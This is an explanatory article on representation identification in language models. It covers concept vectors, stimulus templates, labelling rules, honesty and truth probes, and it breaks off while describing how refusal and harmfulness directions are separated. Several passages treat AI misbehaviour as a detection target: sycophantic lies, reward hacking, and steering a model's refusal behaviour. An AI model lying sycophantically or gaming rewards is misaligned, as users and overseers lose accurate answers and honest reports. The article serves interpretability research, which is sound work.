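# Representation identification: from labelled stimuli to a concept operator

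## The three steps and their terms

Representation identification is the procedure for finding out how a large language model encodes a concept such as honesty, formality or fear. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. While it runs, it computes long lists of numbers. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers stand for, so researchers give the model texts whose relation to the concept they already know, record the numbers, and use them to compute an object that represents the concept inside that model. The object is usually a vector, an ordered list of numbers that marks a direction in space.

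The term "representation identification" comes from *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers. In its scheme, identification is the first half of representation engineering. The second half, representation control, uses the resulting concept operator to change what the model does. Control can also check identification. If researchers add the supposed honesty vector to the model's internal numbers, an intervention called steering, and the answers become more honest, they have some evidence that the vector represents honesty.

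### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

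Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for layer ℓ, leaving aside some rescaling:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

The stream at any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An early layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a score for every possible next token.

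Attention in these models updates the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). So if only the last word of a sentence makes it a lie, the vectors at earlier words cannot reflect the lie.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer, one component and one token position. The component may be the residual stream, the output of the MLP, or the output of a single attention head, one of several that run in parallel in each layer. A fifty-token text in a forty-layer model yields two thousand activations from the residual stream alone, one per token at each layer. A researcher has to decide which to keep.

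### The assumption that a concept is a direction

Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space in which every activation is a point. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the concept is present. To measure this, one takes the dot product of the activation and the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers have largely given up on finding a single neuron for each concept, whose value would rise whenever the concept was present, because individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain.

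Representing concepts as directions also lets a model store more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store this way can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if every feature must be linearly readable. Because the directions overlap slightly, a measurement of one concept also picks up traces of others.

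Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This pattern was less general than it looked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on such analogies but less than 30% on a larger test.

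The linear representation hypothesis comes in several versions. The strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, has clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues, for instance, list language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, has ample evidence but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

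Lee and colleagues propose a stricter version. A claim of linear representation must name a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of data. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b exist such that W·h + b, computed from the activation h, predicts the feature's value with an average error below a stated tolerance. The result can depend on which feature is named. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. The model had a direction for whose piece it was, rather than for the colour that researchers had first labelled.

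Even a perfect score would show only that a concept can be read from an activation, not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues insist on testing the two claims separately. Finding one direction that works also does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and other shapes.

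These doubts matter for representation identification because its most common formulas return a straight direction whatever the model contains. If a concept lies on a circle, the resulting vector will be a poor summary of it, and a researcher could not tell this by looking at the vector.

### The formal definition

Wehner and colleagues write a method of representation identification, RI, as a function with two inputs:

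RI(M, S) → o

Here M is the model, S is a set of strings and o is the concept operator, the object that denotes the model's representation of the concept. The set S is the union of four subsets, any of which may be empty in a given study:

- S+, the positive strings, which exemplify or contain the concept;
- S−, the negative strings, which serve as counterexamples to it;
- S0, the neutral strings, which have nothing to do with it; and
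- S?, the strings whose relation to the concept is unknown.

A stimulus is a string that the method feeds to the model. If the concept is honesty, a truthful confession could be a positive stimulus, a lie a negative one and a soup recipe a neutral one. The set S? would include interview transcripts that nobody has checked. People usually fix each stimulus's relation to the concept in advance, for example through the labels of a dataset, though some methods work it out while they run.

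Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. They allow for concepts that humans have no words for, but labelled stimuli cannot identify these directly, because somebody must be able to name a concept before people can sort the strings by it.

To get from strings to numbers, Wehner and colleagues define an activation-collection function:

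Act(M, X, l, m, p) → A

This step takes the model M and a set of inputs X and extracts the activations at layer l, model component m and token position p. The result A is a set of vectors, one for each input if p picks out a single position. The arguments l, m and p do not appear in RI(M, S), but they affect its result. For example, the same model and texts yield different operators at layers 10 and 30. Many researchers compute an operator for every layer. A statement such as "this is the model's honesty vector" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies where the activations were recorded. Lee and colleagues require the same of any claim about linear representation.

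The definition does not specify the form of the operator o. Most often it is a concept vector, with as many entries as the activations. It can also be a matrix, which can record how the entries of the activations vary together, or a matrix and a vector combined. Each choice assumes something about the geometry of the model's representation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the operator denotes that representation.

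### The steps in one case: honesty

Wehner and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an example adapted from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The example has the three steps that all methods of this kind share.

**Providing the texts.** A researcher takes a list of questions and writes each one twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. The versions with the honesty instruction form the positive set, and those with the lying instruction form the negative set. The two versions of a question are called a contrastive pair because they share the same material and should differ only in the concept, which here is honesty.

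**Recording the activations.** The researcher runs the model on every text and keeps one activation from each, such as the residual stream at a middle layer on the last token. By that token, the model has processed the instruction and the whole question.

**Calculating the operator.** The researcher averages the activations of each set and subtracts one average from the other:

o = μ+ − μ−

where μ+ is the mean of the positive activations and μ− the mean of the negative ones. Other formulas exist, but this difference in means is among the simplest and most popular.

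Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that activations had only three entries and that the researcher used two questions. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Question 1, honest | (2, 5, 1) |
| Question 2, honest | (4, 1, 1) |
| Question 1, lying | (0, 5, 2) |
| Question 2, lying | (2, 1, 0) |

The honest mean is (3, 3, 1) and the lying mean is (1, 3, 1), so the concept vector is (2, 0, 0). The second entry varies widely with the topic of the question, but each question occurs in both sets, so the topic cancels out. The third entry fluctuates from text to text and happens to average out as well. The researcher can then score a new text by taking the dot product of its activation with the concept vector. An activation of (3.5, 2, 0) scores 7 and one of (0.5, 4, 2) scores 1, so the first text lies further towards the honest side.

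A real vector has thousands of entries, and the difference will usually spread over many of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour. Its individual entries therefore have no special standing.

Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common and keeps whatever separates them on average. The sets in this example are meant to differ in honesty, but they certainly differ in the wording of the instruction, and the vector includes that difference along with any difference in honesty. The concept the vector can represent also depends on how the researcher sorts the texts. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes. Sorting statements into true and false ones would give a vector for truth, and a model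 that asserts a false statement it believes would score badly on that vector even though it is honest.

### Other ways to find an operator

The procedure just described belongs to the family that Wehner and colleagues call input reading, because it takes information about the concept from the texts that go into the model. Output optimisation takes that information from the model's outputs. The researcher scores the answers, for instance by how probable a desired answer is compared with an undesired one, and an algorithm adjusts a vector until adding it to the activations improves the score. The vector is chosen for its effect on behaviour, so it may not match how the model itself represents the concept. Unsupervised feature learning starts without a particular concept. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each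 activation from only a few of them. Researchers then work out what the directions mean, and may find none for honesty. Input reading always produces a direction for the chosen concept, even if the model does not represent that concept.

### Where the procedure comes from

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found vectors for concepts in models that classify images. To find one for "striped", they collected photos of striped things and random photos, recorded the model's activations for both at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They then measured how much a small step along it raised the model's score for "zebra". In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

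A randomly chosen set of images also gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the class was consistent across the runs. This guards against meaningless vectors, but less well against vectors that consistently capture the wrong thing. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the photos of CEOs.

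In 2023, Zou and colleagues brought a similar routine to language models and called it linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain imaging. Its steps are to design a stimulus and task, collect neural activity, and construct a linear model. Unlike the subtraction above, the usual version uses no labels. It applies principal component analysis to the differences between pairs of activations to find the direction along which those differences vary most. Typically 5 to 128 stimuli are enough.

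Labels are used at the end, because a principal component has no preferred sign and researchers must decide which end means "true". In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Zou and colleagues used 25 further examples to set the sign and select the best layer. Choosing answers with the resulting vectors gave an average accuracy of 57 to 61% across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, depending on the stimuli. Choosing the answer the model rated most probable gave 32%. This large gap is good evidence that the activations hold information about truth that the standard test misses. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that such readings establish only a correlation.

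Two surveys organised the field in 2025. The definitions above come from Wehner and colleagues. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) keeps Zou's term "representation reading" for much the same activity. It also reserves "concept" for static properties such as truthfulness, and uses "function" for things a model does, such as seeking power. Wehner and colleagues use "concept" for both, and for tasks, entities and personality traits. This wider usage is simpler, and the three steps are the same either way.

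The vector has several names. It is called a concept activation vector in the work on images, and Zou and colleagues call it a reading vector. Others call it a feature vector or, when they intend to change the model's behaviour with it, a steering vector. All of these are concept vectors in the sense used above. Zou's "contrast vector" is not, because it is the difference between two activations that the model computes anew for each input, whereas a concept vector stays fixed once the researcher has calculated it.

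## Building the stimulus set

The two sets of stimuli must differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If every honest text in a study is short and every dishonest one is long, no later calculation on the same activations can separate honesty from brevity.

The stimuli must also evoke the concept in the activations the researcher records. Zou and colleagues found that texts that clearly differ in a concept may not produce clearly different activations, while even unlabelled texts can work well if the prompt asks the model about the concept. The researcher therefore has to choose both the texts and the prompt that surrounds them.

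### Where the texts come from

Most studies take their texts from existing datasets, such as TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, according to Wehner and colleagues. The labels come with the data, and other groups can repeat the work on the same texts. But these datasets were built for other purposes. The false answers in TruthfulQA, for instance, are popular misconceptions, so a vector computed from them could partly represent "widely repeated" instead of "false".

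Writing texts by hand takes more effort but allows more rigorous experiments, because the author can make two texts differ in a single word. Hand-written sets tend to be small, though, and one person's sentences resemble each other, so a vector computed from them may not work on texts in another style.

The cheapest option is to have a language model write the texts, which also works for concepts that no dataset covers. Zou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a background event followed by actions that were very risky, moderately risky or not risky. They also see an advantage in unlabelled texts and texts written by the studied model, which avoid bias from human annotators. Wehner and colleagues warn that the generating model's own biases and errors can become confounds. For example, if the model tends to write longer speeches for liars than for honest people, the honesty vector will also encode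 speech length.

Researchers often mix these sources. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from Wikipedia to separate two people with the same surname, used an existing collection of Shakespearean lines with modern English equivalents, and had OpenAI's o1 model write 100 pairs of plain and poetic sentences. It found that real text sometimes worked better than synthetic text.

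### Four common templates

A template is the fixed wording into which a researcher inserts each text. The examples below adapt four common templates to honesty or truthfulness.

| Template | Positive stimulus | Negative stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| "Amount of concept" question | Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Canberra. The amount of truthfulness in the answer is | The same text with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" |
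| Paired instructions | Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world. The Moon orbits the Earth. | The same text with "a dishonest person" |
| Two-option question | You broke a vase and your host asks who did it. A: I did. B: The cat did. Answer: A | The same text ending in "Answer: B" |
| Concept prefix | Answer as someone who never lies. What do you think of this statement? Money can't buy happiness. | What do you think of this statement? Truth is objective. |

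Zou and colleagues use the "amount of concept" question for what they call concepts, such as truth, risk or happiness. The prompt ends just before the model would answer, so the activation at the last token should hold the information the model will use to choose between, say, "high" and "low". The word "truthfulness" occurs in every prompt, so its presence cannot separate the two sets. A weakness of the template is that it captures a judgement made on request. The model may not represent truthfulness in the same way when it writes its own answer without being asked about truth.

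For functions such as lying or seeking power, Zou and colleagues use paired instructions. In a chat model, the instruction goes in the user's message and the statement in the model's reply. The statement is the same for both instructions, so any difference between the activations at its tokens must come from the instruction. They record an activation at every token of the reply because they reason that the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token. A reply of twenty tokens yields twenty pairs of activations.

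The two-option question comes from work by Panickssery and colleagues on contrastive activation addition, a steering method that computes its vector from contrastive pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two options, and only the answer letter at the end differs. The researcher records the activation at that letter.

This design fails if the honest option always stands under A. The positive set would then consist entirely of prompts ending in A and the negative set of prompts ending in B, and the vector would represent the letter as well as honesty. To see how much the order matters, suppose that the activation at the answer letter is a sum of three parts. The question contributes one part. An honest answer adds a vector c and a dishonest one subtracts it, while the letter A adds a vector l and the letter B subtracts it. If the honest option stands under A in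 a fraction f of the questions, then

μ+ − μ− = 2c + 2(2f − 1)l

The question's own contribution cancels. The result is 2c + 2l when f = 1, an equal mix of honesty and letter, and the letter term disappears when f = ½. Randomising the order of the options brings f close to ½ and also removes the effect of which option comes first. If a coin toss decides the order for each of 100 questions, f will typically be about 0.05 away from ½, which leaves a tenth of the original letter effect. Putting the honest option under A in exactly half of the questions removes the letter effect completely.

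In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) use a concept prefix, a method from earlier work. They put the same question before each of 400 general statements, then add a prefix to half of the resulting prompts. The prefix tells the model to speak as, for example, someone who is afraid of marriage. Only the prefix needs to change for each new concept, so the template is practical for large collections. They use it for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise.

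This method is convenient, but the prefixed prompts are longer than the others, and only they contain an instruction to play a role. The vector for fear of marriage, like every other concept vector found this way, may therefore contain a component for role-playing. Zou's paired instructions avoid this because both versions assign a role, using about the same number of words.

### What a contrastive pair holds fixed

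Three of the four templates in the table produce contrastive pairs, which hold the topic, the length and most of the wording fixed. The prefix template uses different statements in each half, so its prompts are not paired. With 200 statements in each half, differences in topic will roughly average out. Running every statement both with and without the prefix would remove the remaining differences.

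How the stimuli are paired does not affect the difference in means. Wehner and colleagues note that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one set's average from the other's. Including the same topics equally often in both sets protects the vector from differences in topic.

Zou and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the differences within pairs, so the result depends on which stimuli are paired. When both stimuli in a pair share a topic, the topic cancels out of the difference, and the concept is more likely to dominate. If one is about cooking and the other about tax law, the difference also includes the change of topic. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often give satisfactory results, but that pairs that differ only in the concept can give better ones.

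Some concepts do not allow close pairs. When the label depends on the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answers a question correctly, researchers cannot write a close variant of a question and know in advance that the model will get it wrong. The next section explains how such labels arise. Ratings by real people pose a similar difficulty. Beaglehole and colleagues used Amazon reviews of household appliances with the customers' ratings from 1 to 5, and no customer had written a version of the same review for each rating.

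In other cases the concept cannot be separated from its subject matter. Beaglehole and colleagues wanted directions for two readings of the name Newton: Isaac Newton, the physicist, and Cam Newton, the American football player. They collected sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and preceded each with a question asking whether the fact was about Isaac Newton. A sentence about the laws of motion was labelled 1, and one about a quarterback's first season was labelled 0. No small edit can turn one of these sentences into the other and keep it true. The two sets therefore differ in century, country, profession and vocabulary, and all of these differences can enter the vector.

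Mixing football into the Cam Newton vectors did little harm here, because being a football player is part of what makes the name refer to him. Beaglehole and colleagues added the vectors to Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether Newton was born in America. With vectors calculated in one of three ways, the model replied that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. If the concept were honesty and the honest texts came from physics articles, mixing the topic with the concept would ruin the vector.

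### A corpus of two million stories

The method used to be limited to a few concepts at a time, because somebody had to write or find the close pairs. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, removed most of this work by having language models write pairs of stories. Their corpus covers 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist (a named opposite), in 148 classes they chose for relevance to AI safety. Choosing a different antagonist gives a different vector, as a later section explains.

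For each pair, people supply only one or two sentences of guidance, which Scherbakov and colleagues drafted with help from language models. One pair contrasts genuine pursuit of a goal with reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without fulfilling its purpose. In its guidance, one agent works towards the intended objective and another exploits the reward system, and the contrast lies in whether someone solves the problem or only appears to.

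A generating model receives this guidance together with a language and a genre. It first writes ten setups, each with a protagonist, a starting situation and some constraints. It then writes two stories of 200 to 400 words from each setup, one for the concept and one for the antagonist. The two stories therefore share their characters, situation and general course.

The rest of the design varies whatever the concept should not depend on. There are five languages (English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, among them diaries, news reports, fables, memos and speeches. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, each produced the full set. The count for one pair is therefore

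5 languages × 10 genres × 10 setups × 2 generators = 1,000 setups

which gives 1,000 stories for each of the two poles, the concept and the antagonist. Over all 1,036 pairs this comes to 2,072,000 stories. The whole corpus cost about $500 to generate, or 48 cents per pair.

Scherbakov and colleagues built on Sofroniew and colleagues, who earlier in 2026 had found vectors for emotions using synthetic stories generated independently for each emotion. Scherbakov and colleagues object that a vector for calm could then pick up whatever topics, tone and plots the generator happened to choose for calm people. Shared setups control for the topic and much of the plot. The stories also rarely name the concept, which makes it unlikely that a vector for honesty just detects the word "honesty". For the median pair, none of the 2,000 stories contains the name of its own pole.

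Using the same setups for both poles cannot remove a difference that the generator introduces every time it switches poles. If honest characters nearly always end up happy and deceitful ones in disgrace, the two sets differ in mood in all five languages and all ten genres. Adding more stories of the same kind would only make the estimate of this difference more precise. A later section describes tests on other kinds of text that check whether such differences spoiled the vectors.

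### The same stories in five formats

A finished story can reach the model in several ways. Scherbakov and colleagues compared five:

- the bare story;
- the story after a heading that names the two poles, the guidance, the language and the genre;
- the story as a message from a user;
- the story as the model's reply to a request for a short story; and
- the story as the model's reply to a request that contains all the details in the heading.

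They always computed the vector from the story's tokens, leaving out the heading or request. They then compared the vectors from different formats by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in several thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

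In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between two formats, averaged over all concepts, ranged from about 0.92 (23 degrees) for the bare story and the reply to the detailed request to about 0.97 (14 degrees) for the bare story and the story with a heading. The same two pairs had the lowest and highest averages in Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

Scherbakov and colleagues call the vectors "almost identical" and conclude that no single format is responsible for the direction. That is fair for most purposes, though an angle of 23 degrees is not negligible. They ran the first two formats on the base model and the other three on the version trained to follow instructions, so some comparisons change the model as well as the format. The change of model does not explain all of the difference, because the user's message and the reply to the detailed request both ran on the instruction-trained model and still had a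 similarity of only 0.924.

The format matters most for concepts about how somebody presents an answer: verbosity versus terseness, stating assumptions versus burying them, and working backward from a goal. It hardly changed the directions for comforting versus tormenting and violence versus physical safety. Scherbakov and colleagues explain this by register, the style of language that suits a situation. They argue that asking for a story changes the register, which rotates the directions that encode it.

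One of their own results fits this explanation badly. Formality against casualness is almost purely a contrast of register, yet it is among the six most stable pairs. The sensitive concepts may have something else in common, since many of them describe how an assistant answers a request, and the formats differ in whether they include a request and an assistant.

The comparison shows that format has a modest effect. But all five formats contain the same stories, so it doesn't test whether stories by a different writer would change the results.

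### Equal accuracy and different directions

Zou and colleagues had approached that question in 2023 by reading truthfulness from three unrelated sets of stimuli. The first contained 50 questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a dataset of school science questions. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote the second, five question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness. The third used the six example questions from TruthfulQA's standard prompt, each with its true answer and a false one written by the same model. They computed vectors from each set for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and used the vectors to choose answers on TruthfulQA.

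| Stimuli | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 science questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| 5 examples written by the 13B model | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| 6 standard examples with false answers added | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

Zou and colleagues used the 25 extra labelled examples mentioned in the previous section to set the sign and the layer for the science questions. For the examples written by the 13B model, they used five more of the same kind, and for the standard examples they reused the same six.

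Over 15 trials, the results for the science questions had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the other two sets. Much of this spread probably arose because Zou and colleagues drew a new random sample of science questions for each trial, so it doesn't necessarily mean that science questions make worse stimuli. In related experiments with equally small samples, they found that occasional runs did much worse than average, which they attribute to superficial features that the sampled texts happened to share.

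Zou and colleagues conclude from the similar averages that the model has a consistent internal concept of truthfulness. The results show that each set yields a direction related to truth, since all of them beat the 32% that comes from picking the most probable answer, but not that the sets yield the same direction. For the 13B model, two of the vectors chose the right answer 53.1% and 54.2% of the time. Two vectors with these accuracies could both be right on as few as 7% of the questions, with only one of them right on each of the others.

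Even perfect accuracy would not show that a vector represents the intended concept. Suppose that activations had two entries, one for truth and one for a confident tone. If every true answer in the test set were confident, with activation (1, 1), and every false answer were hesitant, with activation (−1, −1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both separate true answers from false ones perfectly, although they are perpendicular and only the first represents truth. Only (0, 1) would misclassify a confident false answer as true.

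The story corpus allows a direct check because two models wrote it independently from the same guidance. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from one generator's stories and used them to classify the other's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about its antagonist, where chance is 0.5. The median AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.998 in the three models they tested. However, the vectors from the two generators had a median cosine of only about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees.

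Chance variation between stories cannot explain this angle. Each generator contributed 500 stories per pole, and vectors from two halves of the mixed corpus, each also with 500 stories per pole, have a cosine of 0.994 or higher. Changing the language mattered less than changing the generator. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared the vector from one language with the vector from the other four, the median cosine was about 0.95. These results give some support to the warning that a generating model can leave its own habits in the stimuli. Those habits did not hurt classification within the corpus, but they turned the vector further than any change of format did on average.

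Mixing the generators, as Scherbakov and colleagues do for their final vectors, reduces the problem. Suppose each generator's vector is the sum of a common part and an individual part, all these parts are perpendicular to each other, and the two individual parts are equally long. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.87, each has a cosine of 0.93 with the common part. Their average has a cosine of 0.96 with it, because averaging shrinks the individual parts relative to the common part. A third and fourth generator would bring the average closer still. But the common part includes every habit the generators share, and language models that learned from similar text may share many. Stories by human authors would be a better check on these shared habits than stories by another model.

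## The rule that assigns labels

Before computing anything, a researcher needs a rule for labelling stimuli as positive or negative, because the texts alone do not determine the labels. For example, four prompts might follow the style of Zou and colleagues' paired instructions but include false statements as well as true ones. Three sensible rules would each label these prompts differently.

| Instruction | Statement in the reply | Label by truth | Label by instruction | Label by match between the two |
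|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The Moon orbits the Earth. | + | + | + |
| Honest | The Earth orbits the Moon. | − | + | − |
| Dishonest | The Moon orbits the Earth. | + | − | − |
| Dishonest | The Earth orbits the Moon. | − | − | + |

Any four activations can be written as a shared part b plus or minus three vectors: t for the truth of the statement, i for the instruction and m for the match. The signs come from the table, so the second prompt has the activation b − t + i − m. The difference in means is 2t when the labels follow truth, 2i when they follow the instruction and 2m when they follow the match. The other two vectors cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus in each set.

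Leaving out some of the prompts mixes the targets. For example, if all the statements are true, labelling by instruction gives 2i + 2m, because the instruction and the match then change together.

### Truth, instruction and belief

The usual recipe for an honesty vector produces this mixture. Zou and colleagues took only true statements from an existing dataset and labelled each example by whether its instruction was to be honest or dishonest. Their vector distinguished the two kinds of instruction in held-out examples more than 90% of the time. The test used the same labelling rule as the training, so the result is little evidence that the vector detects lies the model wasn't instructed to tell.

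They therefore also tried scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. The readings differed clearly between a reply that admitted copying homework and one that claimed a killing was self-defence, though two scenarios are only an illustration. In another scenario, a student has to report a poor grade. The detector built from the vector responded to the words "say that I did better", even though the model was explaining why it would not lie. A vector labelled by instruction can evidently respond to the subject of lying as well as to lies.

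Labelling answers by factual truth has a different weakness, because it puts two kinds of false answer in the negative set. Zou and colleagues distinguish capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, from dishonesty, where it says something other than what it believes.

Labelling by belief requires a way to establish what the model believes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ask the model a multiple-choice science or mathematics question without context and take its answer as its belief. They then ask again with a biography in which the user claims expertise and names a preferred answer. They label the response a sycophantic lie if the model switches to the user's answer and honest if it keeps its original answer. Paired responses share the question and the biography and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's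 reply, so close pairs are sometimes possible even when the label depends on behaviour.

The first answer is an imperfect measure of belief. An unsure model may treat a claimed doctorate in mathematics as evidence and revise its belief, and this rule would label the new answer a lie.

Ying and colleagues also built a set from the last two rows of the table, where the instruction always asks for a dishonest person. They stipulate that the true statement counts as the lie because it violates what the user expects. Under the definition of honesty that Zou and colleagues use, a model is honest when it asserts a true statement that it believes, whatever the user expected.

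They used these sets to measure how far the targets differ. They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely above chance, on sycophantic lies and on the set with inverted expectations.

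In the opposite direction, the probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked the false ones higher. The vectors from the table suggest why. When all instructions are dishonest and labels are assigned by match, the difference in means is 2m − 2t. For ordinary statements it is 2m + 2t, if an ordinary prompt works like an instruction to be honest. The dot product of these two vectors is 4(|m|² − |t|²), which is negative whenever truth affects the activations more than the match does. This is only part of the explanation, since it also predicts scores below 0.5 for probes trained on ordinary statements and tested on inverted expectations.

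When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on all of them. The labels therefore share a direction that training on one set had not isolated, so the results from probes trained on one set don't show that the model has several unrelated notions of truth. A rule applied to a narrow set can yield a mixture of the shared direction and others that work only for that set.

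They also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses these directions by measuring the difference in log-probability between a correct answer and an incorrect one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the common direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and they give no evidence that the model relies on the direction that fits the most labels.

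The relation between two targets can also change with training. Probes trained on factual statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, which were trained further as assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. A researcher who has shown that two labelling rules give similar vectors in one model therefore has to repeat the check for each new model.

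Comparing the vectors themselves is less straightforward than it looks. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that takes account of how the activations vary explained 98%:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

Here v and w are the two probe vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the test texts, so it is unsurprising that it predicts their success so well. It is useful because two vectors can have a low cosine and still rank texts alike, when they differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

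A labelling rule determines a vector only once the texts it applies to are specified, which matters for work that relies on the ordinary cosine. Two results show this dependence. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular directions for correct answers on different tasks, and uses this to explain why probes trained on one task fail on another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares probes for the same target fitted to two differently composed sets. The probes were nearly identical in the early layers, but their cosine fell to between 0.53 and 0.59 at the last layer. These cosines do not establish how much the resulting readings differ.

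Using a two-way label also means assuming that its poles are opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by finding one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If the two were exact opposites, their cosine would be −1. The average over 16 language models was above −1 with every probe, and the probe that generalised better gave the less opposed pair. Subtracting false from true cannot show this, because it gives a single vector, which reversing the labels only reverses.

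### Harmful requests and refused requests

Many labels describe the content of a text, so anyone can assign them without running the model. Wehner and colleagues' examples range from checking for words about weddings to judging whether a passage has a certain style. Other labels describe what the model did, such as whether it answered correctly or refused, and assigning them requires running it first. The same request can then be a positive stimulus for one model and a negative one for another.

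A well-behaved chat model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so labelling requests by harm sorts nearly all of them the same way as labelling them by refusal. Earlier studies subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones and called the result a refusal direction. They could not determine from these labels whether the direction represented refusal, harm or both.

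Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two with the model's mistakes. They sorted requests into four groups:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | expected | mistake |
| Harmless | mistake | expected |

The harmless requests that models refuse tend to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Zhao and colleagues decided whether a response was a refusal by searching it for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

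They recorded activations in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the fixed markers that the chat template adds to every request. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request but has not begun to answer.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of the two expected groups and asked which average the mistakes resembled more. The score for an activation h was

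s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

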